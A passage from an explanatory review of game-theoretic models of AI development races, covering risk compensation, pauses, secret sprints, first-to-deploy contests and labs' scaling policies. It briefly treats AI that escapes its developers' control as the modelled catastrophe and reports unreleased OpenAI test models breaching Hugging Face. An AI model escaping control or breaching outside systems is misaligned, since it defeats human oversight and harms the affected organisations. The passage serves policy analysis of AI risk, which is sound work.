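or e > 0.4. If its best version had only a 10 percent chance of winning and still had a 20 percent chance of disaster, it would gamble only if e were above 0.67. A laggard with an enmity of 0.6 would gamble with the better version and give up with the worse one.

The full model, in which the race can last many periods, gives a similar pattern. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, the laggard deploys early. Catching up would then make the race safer, because the former laggard could get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because both states start deploying once they are level. If enmity is low enough, neither deploys until it has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

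In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always makes the leader safer, because the laggard can't win by luck. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, however, the laggard has some chance of winning in any period, however large the gap. The leader may also deploy a riskier version itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but the main results still hold.

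Stafford and colleagues hold the speed of research fixed in their model, so it doesn't directly show what a pause would do. But a pause by the leader would let the laggard catch up, and the effect would depend on what the laggard was doing before. A desperate laggard might become more careful, while one that had been waiting might start to deploy. A leading lab therefore needs to know how badly its rival wants to avoid coming second before it can tell whether a pause will help. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the results as a reason to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster.

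### When safer technology leads to more risk

Labs and governments could try to reduce the danger by making the technology safer instead of slowing down. This can fail because of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a driver might go faster after fitting better brakes.

Stafford and colleagues show how this can happen with an enmity of 0.3 and a leader one level of knowledge ahead. Each time a state deploys its strongest version, there is some probability of disaster, which safety research can lower. Deploying a weaker version has a fixed 5 percent risk. The states change their behaviour when the risk of the strongest version passes about 20 percent, and again at about 17 percent. The last column shows the total risks calculated from the model with the same inputs.

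| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | What the states do | Risk that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits; both deploy their strongest if the laggard catches up | 10% |
| 16% | Both deploy their strongest version at once | 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy their strongest version at once | 11% |

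Lowering the risk of the strongest version from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Even if that version's risk falls to 10 percent, the total risk is still well above the original 4 percent. Each further improvement reduces the total risk only after both states are already deploying their strongest versions.

Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are willing to deploy more dangerous versions, so safety research is more likely to help right away between them than between moderate rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety result until it is good enough to make a large difference, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it.

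The table shows the safest equilibrium at each level, so the increase doesn't come from pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium the states will reach. It does depend on how few options they have, because with only three levels of knowledge, a small change in safety can move a state from waiting to full deployment. A lab that can adjust its speed gradually might offset only part of a safety improvement by speeding up, as happens in Gan's model.

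### Gan's race through the takeoff

In a November 2026 working paper, Gan quantifies how much competition speeds up AI development. He models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The results are illustrative because Gan chooses inputs to fit a scenario instead of estimating them from data. Several inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

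Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, and quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace. If a lab spends x percent on capability research throughout, its takeoff lasts T months, where

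2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

At x = 50 this gives 18 months. Halving the research share to 25 percent adds only about four months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage. Takeoff would be much longer only if the share were cut drastically.

The hazard has two sources. Having a model of a given capability in use adds hazard every month, and training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows adds hazard with every step up in capability. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the normal rate cuts later hazards to about 36 percent of what they would have been. An extra month of delay gives more knowledge at each stage but also more time exposed to danger. At 50 percent research, the extra knowledge outweighs the added exposure, and one more month would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. Gan calls this the value of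 a month.

Labs stop slowing down when another month of delay is worth no more to them than it costs. Gan calls that cost the hurdle. Under a shared rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the only cost is delayed profit. Gan sets this at 0.25 percent a month, so the labs should keep slowing down as long as another month lowers the hazard by more than that.

A racing lab has a higher hurdle. By waiting a month alone, it loses the same 0.25 percent and also some of its chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's calibration, the prize is worth three times what a lab has without it, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The lost chance costs the lab about 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. The lab also counts only a third of the hazard reduction, because its own speed accounts for a third of the industry's hazard. With V as the value of a month, it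 accepts the delay only if

V/3 ≥ 0.25 + 2.5

so its hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. For N labs, Gan's general formula is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ (0.075 here) measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π (0.5) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The hurdle of 8.3 consists of 0.25 for waiting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest.

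| | Capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

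Gan chooses κ so that racing labs put 50 percent into research, which makes the 18 months in the first row an input rather than a prediction. Gan then uses the model to work out what the labs would do under other conditions, such as a common rule. Gan reasons that waiting costs and the hazard externality together give a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so they can't explain labs going that fast. In this model, only the contest can account for the rest.

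The contest's share of the danger is harder to determine because it depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. To make up for any loss of winning chances, a lab that counts a third of the hazard needs a hazard reduction three times as large as a lab that counts all of it would need. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

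### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one of the three labs to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The last column gives the resulting risk reduction as a proportion of the reduction when a common rule holds all three labs to that same share.

| Restrained lab's research | Each rival's research | Probability of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Probability if all three do the same | Share of the common rule's reduction |
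|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Labs' speeds are weak complements in this case: when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down somewhat too. Most of the fall in risk comes directly from the first lab's slowdown. If that lab cut its research speed to 0.06 percent and its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown to 35 percent lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

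Slowdowns can also be substitutes, meaning that one lab's slowdown leads its rivals to speed up. When one lab slows, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. This gives the rival more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But it can also bring the rival closer to an even chance of winning, where a head start raises its chance the most, which is a reason to speed up.

In Gan's baseline, when one of three labs with equal chances drops out, the other two slow a little because speed becomes slightly less attractive compared with what they could lose. A lab without the prize is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, so a lab with a one in three chance of winning has an expected value of 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. A small head start raises its chance of winning in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its present chance. The value of the head start is therefore proportional to 3 × 1/3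 × 2/3 = 0.67, which is a third of the lab's expected value. After one lab drops out, the other two each have a one in two chance. Each lab's expected value rises to 2.5, while the figure for the head start rises to 0.75, which is 30 percent of 2.5.

With five labs and the same prize, the corresponding figure would rise from 30 to 32 percent when one dropped out, and the remaining four would have a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, when one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much, and Gan's baseline is exactly at that boundary. Whether rivals in a real three-lab market slow down or speed up could therefore depend on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

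A voluntary promise by all three labs to use 0.06 percent would not hold in this model. At such a slow pace, another month is worth far less than the racing hurdle of 8.3, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

### More labs, open research and safety audits

Adding labs raises the hurdle, because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, the hurdle is 5 percent a month, the labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five labs, capability research takes 95 percent of computing power, which is all that is left after safety gets 5 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent.

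Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates. This result agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues but not with Polborn's earlier model.

Publishing research would have the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would share one frontier and reach each stage together, so no lab could get ahead and there would be no race. Each lab's research would also raise the hazard for the whole frontier and bring everyone's arrival closer in the same proportion. A lab would therefore weigh all the hazard from its research against all the time saved. This would also remove the externality, and labs would slow to the same average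 of 0.06 percent as under a common rule.

In practice, labs delay publication, which gives them a temporary head start, and keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The model counts only the hazard from AI that escapes its developers' control, not from misuse, so it doesn't justify publishing the weights of an AI that could help someone make a virus.

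Gan also applies the model to the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. If the labs kept racing, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability would be 4.1 percent. In the model, the accord could therefore reduce risk, but it would not slow the race.

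Part of the benefit of safer methods is lost in the same way. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs stayed at 50 percent research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Racing labs would instead move to 61 percent research, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, the labs' response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. This is also risk compensation, but it only reduces the benefit, while in the example from Stafford and colleagues it reverses the benefit.

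The response to a 25 percent safety share also shows a weakness of the model. The labs put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave no computing power for customers, which they can do only because their payoffs leave out what customers pay during the takeoff. A real lab that needs that money to buy chips couldn't race so hard, though it might also release faster to earn more. The model doesn't include either effect.

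### The inputs that overturn Gan's results

The results depend heavily on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is assumed to be. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 points instead of 69. The contest would then account for 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality would be more important. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, losses from waiting and the externality would push labs past 50 percent research without any contest, so Gan's argument that the contest must explain their speed fails.

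Gan points out that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that his own figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, whereas the researchers also considered futures without one. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether the right figure is 15 percent or 75. Someone who thinks it is 10 percent can't use Gan's calibration to argue that the contest is to blame.

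The results also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium, because each month is so dangerous that speeding up avoids a lot of exposure. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 rather than refitting it, labs race at 95 percent when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months. With a 36-month takeoff, the main results are much the same, and the probability under a common rule is 4 percent.

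The calibration also fails if more than about 79 percent of the full-speed hazard comes from dangerous models being in use, because a slower takeoff prolongs that exposure. The speed of the race is very sensitive to κ, which measures how much a head start matters. If a head start matters half as much, racing labs put only 8 percent into research and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it matters twice as much, they put in 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent.

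The results also depend on how much labs learn about safety while they wait. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of independent safety assessments would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would do the same. If the pause would leave the probability above about 49 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed race. If safety research is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, labs race at 95 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 89 percent. If labs learned nothing while they waited, delay would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even under a common rule they would go as fast as they could.

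## Racing and pausing over time

In Gan's model, each lab picks a research share and keeps to it. Real labs can watch each other, pause and resume, so each can make its restraint depend on what its rivals do. Some lab leaders say they would like to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he said he thought so. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Whether two labs could hold back without such an agreement depends on how dangerous racing is, how far one is ahead of the other, and how soon each finds out what the other is doing.

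### A safety threshold that rises

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit. Safety is a threshold that rises by g units a year whatever the firms do, where g is between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. At g = 0.5, it takes two years to rise as much as a firm's capability does in one year of racing. A firm level with the threshold can pace, or stay level with it, by moving at speed g.

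There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns profits at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

so α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. The model assumes that α is larger than β, which means that both firms earn more if both advance together. Future profits are discounted at a rate r.

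Suppose the two firms start level, exactly at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. Let r = 0.10, α = 0.10, β = 0.04 and g = 0.5. If both race, their profits grow by α − β, or 6 percent a year. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, at 3 percent. Discounting takes off 10 percent a year in both cases, and racing also carries the hazard. The present values are

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 0.07 = 14.3

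racing: 1 / (r − α + β + h) = 1 / (0.04 + h)

Here h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. Racing is worth 20 if h is 0.01, or 1 percent a year, and 11.1 if h is 0.05. Racing and pausing are worth the same at h = 0.03.

The effective hazard can be well above the hazard at the start of a race. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by half a percentage point each year the firms race. For these firms, that is as bad as a constant hazard of about 4.4 percent, because the later, more dangerous years are also more profitable.

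This calculation ranks only two joint outcomes. It shows that both firms would prefer joint pacing at a hazard of 4 percent, but it doesn't show that they would actually pace. In the Ship/Delay game, both labs shipped even though both preferred joint delay.

### Which plans are stable

To predict what the firms would do, Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each firm's plan depends only on the current capabilities and the current threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan from any position, including positions the two plans would never lead to. They test two pairs of plans. In the racing pair, both firms always race. In the pacing pair, firms that are level at the threshold move along it together, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it against a racing follower.

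The result depends on two cutoffs, each equal to the growth a firm loses by slowing from full speed to g. If both firms slow, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), which is 3 percentage points a year in the example. If only one firm slows, it loses (1 − g)α, or 5 points, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits.

| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Pair of plans in equilibrium |
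|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 3% | 14.3 | 14.3 | Both |
| 4% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Both |
| 5% | 11.1 | 14.3 | Both |
| 6% | 10 | 14.3 | Pacing |

When the hazard is below 3 percent, pacing breaks down because a firm can always race alone. A firm that does so sets the frontier, so the risk is the same as if both raced, and its rival is no more capable than in a joint race. Racing therefore gives the firm at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does. At a hazard of 1 percent, that value is 20, so the firm won't accept the 14.3 it would get from pacing.

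Between 3 and 5 percent, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it just by slowing down, because the result depends on what the rival does once they are level.

When the hazard is above 5 percent, the racing pair fails because it requires the leading firm to race when it could do better by pacing. Suppose the hazard is 6 percent, the leader is exactly at the threshold, and its rival never slows down. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up 5 points of growth but avoids the 6 percent hazard, and it can start racing again before the rival catches up.

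This result is narrower than the claim that high risk makes firms pace. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, the other can't reduce the risk by slowing down, however high the hazard is. Racing by both firms fails to be an equilibrium only because a firm that was ahead would choose not to race. Fudenberg and Koh also don't prove that pacing is the only equilibrium in that case.

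The low-hazard result has a limit too, since it shows only that no Markov equilibrium keeps level firms pacing along the threshold forever. The paper's proof that racing is the only possible outcome, even when firms can react to everything that has happened so far, requires heavier discounting. With these values of α and β, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 19.3 percent, but at a hazard of 1 percent they add up to only 11 percent.

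When firms can react to each other's past choices, they can also threaten each other. Under one such threat, both firms pace, but if either ever departs from the pace, both race forever. In the example, if the hazard can never exceed 5 percent, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is the same 3 percent cutoff as before.

But firms can use the same kind of threat to support a riskier arrangement, in which they take turns, one racing while the other waits. They can do this if profits respond strongly enough to a firm's own capability (α greater than r + h) and the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs. Both firms then earn more than they would by pacing, despite the danger. So cooperation between labs doesn't guarantee safety, at least when the labs count only their own profits.

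Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 3 and 5 percent to 1.2 and 2 percent. At a constant hazard of 4 percent, both firms racing would then no longer be an equilibrium. This result is more hopeful than the earlier examples of risk compensation. The result is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety work is almost as fast as racing, because racing firms take so long to reach serious danger.

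All of this also requires the firms to know where the threshold is, but nobody can say what level of capability current safety methods can handle. Firms that disagreed about the threshold could each believe they were pacing while one accused the other of racing.

### When one firm is ahead

In the pacing pair, a follower races even though the aim is to keep the frontier slow. This adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. Racing raises the follower's profits and shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to wait.

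The leader has to decide whether pacing is worth letting the follower catch up. If the hazard is 4 percent and the leader is exactly at the threshold, racing forever keeps its lead and earns it 12.5 for each unit of its present yearly profit. If it paces, its profit grows by only 1 percent a year while the follower catches up (gα − β = 0.05 − 0.04), and by 3 percent a year once both are pacing. Pacing is worth 13.8 when the lead is one year, so the leader lets the follower catch up, but only 12.2 when the lead is six years, so it races. The leader switches from pacing to racing at a lead of about 4.6 years.

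A dominant lab may prefer to race rather than use its position to slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead made the leader safer, but here it makes the leader less willing to let its rival catch up, and the rival won't slow down until it has. At hazards of 5 percent or more, the leader paces regardless of the size of its lead.

Firms that are already above the threshold are in a worse position because they have to pause until safety catches up. During the pause, their profits don't grow and their existing models stay dangerous. At a constant hazard of 4 percent, two firms at the same level will pause if they are no more than about one unit above the threshold, a gap that safety takes about two years to close. If they are further above it, they do better by racing forever.

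Two firms that race from the threshold get half a unit further above it each year. After about two years, they pass the last point at which both would agree to stop. An agreement to pause that would have held a year earlier no longer does, because the wait has become too long and too dangerous to be worth it, even though the hazard in this example hasn't changed. A higher hazard leaves more time. At 5 percent, the limit is 1.8 units, which takes about three and a half years to reach.

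### Capabilities that rivals can't see

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but real labs work on AI models for months before anyone outside sees them. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model becomes public, and starts to produce profits and risk, only after a lag of L years. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret for L years before its rival reacts. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead if both firms race from then on.

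With the figures used so far and a constant hazard of 4 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if the lag is longer than about 9.3 years, so a lag of a few months would hardly matter. At 3.1 percent, just above the break-even hazard, pacing fails if the lag is longer than about nine months.

The limit also depends on how much of a firm's profit comes at its rival's expense, so it can differ greatly between two industries that would gain equally from pacing. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.94 instead of 0.10 and 0.04. The difference is still 0.06, so at a hazard of 4 percent, joint pacing and joint racing are worth 14.3 and 12.5, as before. But pacing now fails if the lag is longer than about three and a half months. A secret sprint of that length produces a lead of about seven weeks. When β is 0.94, that lead raises the cheater's profit by about 14 percent over what it would earn in a level race,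 compared with 0.6 percent when β is 0.04.

If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is possible at any lag, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if its rival never found out. Joint racing also remains possible at every lag in this version, where the only test is whether a firm could gain by changing its whole plan at the start. Openness can make pacing possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators.

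Models that OpenAI was still testing breached Hugging Face, which makes it hard to accept the assumption that a hidden model is harmless until its release. If hidden models were dangerous too, a developer that sprinted in secret would face the risk before earning anything from its model. That would make cheating less attractive, but any cheating would be more dangerous.

### When stopping is final

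*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped, and both keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will race past a certain point. This is the first point where, if the two firms are level and only one takes a further step, that firm's profit would rise by a percentage no greater than the hazard of the step. A firm can stop there without fear of being left behind, because its rival will see that it has stopped and will have no reason to go on alone.

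The ceiling can be very high. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh plot, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The ceiling comes after about 3.5 units of time, when the cumulative probability of disaster is 78 percent. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after about 1.9 units, at 44 percent. With two active firms, the frontier is somewhere between those points. Perfect observation prevents an endless race in this case, but the firms may still accept a large risk before they stop.

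If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops is stuck with its old technology while its rival, unaware of the stop, continues to advance and create risk. If news travels faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose that at every level each firm would stop if its rival did, but each thinks the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Faster detection can make things worse at this level of trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection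 restores the early stop.

Perfect observation rules out endless racing when stopping is final, but endless racing is still possible under perfect observation in the model with pauses. The two models differ in several ways, and one important difference is whether a stop is final. A firm that has stopped for good has proved that it won't race, so its rival can safely respond, whereas a firm that has paused has proved very little because it can start racing again.

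### A race with a finish line

In both of these models, a firm that falls behind still earns something. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) instead assumes that the first to deploy AGI takes everything. The suicide region mentioned earlier comes from this model.

Tan's players are two states. Each can deploy at a cost I, and the chance that its AGI is safe, π, rises with the time T spent on safety research:

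π = 1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the speed of learning. If the AGI is safe, the first to deploy gets V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose D.

Let V = 100, I = 10, D = 1,000 and λ = 0.4 a year. After four years of research, π is about 80 percent. A state that deploys now expects

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

If its rival deploys instead, it expects −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Deploying is also very bad, but it is 70 better than letting the rival deploy. A worse disaster wouldn't change that difference, as in the earlier example of labs racing for something neither wants. It would still be 70 if D were 10,000. Each state deploys whenever V is above 12.5, although with D at 1,000, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 262.5.

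Waiting is normally valuable because it lets a player learn before taking an irreversible step. It would be valuable here too if both states waited. After seven and a half years of research, π would be 95 percent, and the state that deployed would expect a gain of 35. Fear of pre-emption removes this value because a state that waits alone expects its rival to act first, in which case it would lose the prize and still face the risk.

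In this argument, the rival is certain to deploy if a state waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability z, and that otherwise nothing happens for now, which counts as zero. Waiting is then worth −200z, so deploying, which is worth −130, is better only if z is above 65 percent. With D at 10,000, z would have to be above 96.5 percent, so a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive when the rival's deployment is uncertain.

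Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. In a nuclear stand-off, a state that doesn't strike survives as long as the other side doesn't strike either, so waiting has a payoff of zero. With the numbers above, the prize needed to justify a first strike would be 262.5 instead of 12.5, and it would rise with the losses from war. The pessimism about AGI comes from what each state expects the other to do, and these expectations also separate the two equilibria in the model with pauses.

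Beliefs about safety can make pre-emption more tempting. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance, being first also seems to prevent a ten-point increase in the risk of losing 1,000. Preventing that increase is worth 100, more than the 80 the state expects from the prize. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If each side believes its own AGI is safer, at least one is wrong, and a disaster that makes both more afraid will make both hurry.

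Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. If the winner had to share the prize equally, nobody would gain by being first. Alternatively, the state that deployed an unsafe AGI could be made liable for an extra loss. In the example, that liability would have to be 1,000, as large as the shared loss itself, to raise the threshold from 12.5 to 262.5. (The formula in Tan's December 2025 draft gives a required liability of zero when the winner takes everything, which contradicts the payoffs it is based on.)

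Monitoring rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. If a leader can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, it can continue its safety work without worrying about pre-emption. But near the end of the race, a laggard that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### Pausing from behind

If a leader hurries only because someone is close behind, the laggard can reduce that pressure by stopping. The forum post *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a laggard that can't win should stop and show the leader that it has stopped. The laggard will lose either way, but the leader can then take more time over safety, which makes the laggard less likely to die in a disaster. The leader should slow down too, because it will win either way and would rather win safely.

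Tan's figures can illustrate this. Suppose the leader could deploy now and the laggard can't for another year. If the laggard keeps going, the leader deploys just before the year is up, when π is about 86 percent. The leader's expected payoff is then −59 and the laggard's is −135. If the laggard pauses for two and a half years, the leader can wait three and a half years, until π is 95 percent. The pause raises the leader's expected payoff to 35 and the laggard's to −50, before counting what the leader loses by collecting its prize later.

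Pausing makes sense for the laggard only if it has little chance of winning, second place brings no prize worth racing for, and it would rather its rival win than have a disaster. How small its chance of winning must be depends on the stakes. With D at 1,000, the laggard should pause even if it would certainly win by racing. With D at 100, it should pause only if its chance of winning is below about 11 percent. Stafford and colleagues' desperate laggard, which gambles to avoid losing, does not meet these conditions.

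The leader must be able to see that the laggard has stopped and to notice in time if it starts again. Otherwise the laggard could catch up in secret while the leader pauses, and would no longer have to accept defeat. The extra time must also make the AI safer. If there are several laggards, all of them would have to pause, because any that kept going would limit how long the leader could wait.

In a May 2026 edit, the post's author withdrew most of the argument, writing that AI progress may not be smooth enough for events to unfold this way and that a short pause seems far too little to solve alignment. The second doubt is about λ. If λ were 0.04 instead of 0.4, three and a half more years of research would raise π only from about 15 to 26 percent. Pausing would still help the laggard, but a disaster would remain the likely result.

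The post and Tan's paper disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Tan's main model, either state could deploy at any moment, so waiting is too risky for both. In the post, one side is clearly behind, and a visible pause lengthens that gap. Tan makes the same point about the leader, which can wait when its rival is verifiably far away.

The real conflict is with the model with pauses, in which the follower races and the leader lets it catch up. Suppose again that the hazard is 4 percent and α = 0.10, and that the follower stops permanently while the leader is at the threshold. The follower's progress would no longer reduce the leader's profits. Racing would be worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.10 + 0.04) = 25 to the leader and pacing 1 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 20, so the leader would race. If the follower raced instead, a leader less than about 4.6 years ahead would pace, so the follower's pause would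 make the frontier move faster.

The difference comes from when labs earn money. In the post, nobody earns anything before the finish line, and the leader hurries only because the follower might get there first. In the model with pauses, the leader earns more with every advance, and a follower that has stopped for good has nothing more to offer the leader in return for slowing down. Before pausing, a follower would have to know how much of the leader's speed comes from fear of being overtaken and how much from the revenue from better models.

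## How AI labs have made the choice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules about the safeguards a dangerous model needs, and all three sets of rules let the lab take rivals' actions into account. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide whether to hold back particular models. Those decisions let readers compare the labs' conduct with their rules and see whether restraint by one lab changes what the others do.

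### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, it was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

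The promise always had an exception, which was very narrow in 2023. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to regulate. The wider exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think many readers took the promise to be firmer than it was.

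Because its safety policy is voluntary, Anthropic can revise its commitments, and it dropped another one with less notice. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the definition was still incomplete when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy lacked the warning-sign tests Anthropic had also promised.

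Anthropic made a major revision to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises unconditionally to keep at least its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

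The recommendations are much more demanding. A developer whose models reach a dangerous level of capability should make a strong argument that the models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer will probably also need security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. Anthropic used to present some of these measures as its own obligations, but it now says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

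### When Anthropic has to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix on competitors that states when the company must delay. The two clauses that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which is a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The bar is also met if AI progress reaches twice its fastest earlier pace, the automation of AI research plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate.

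| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
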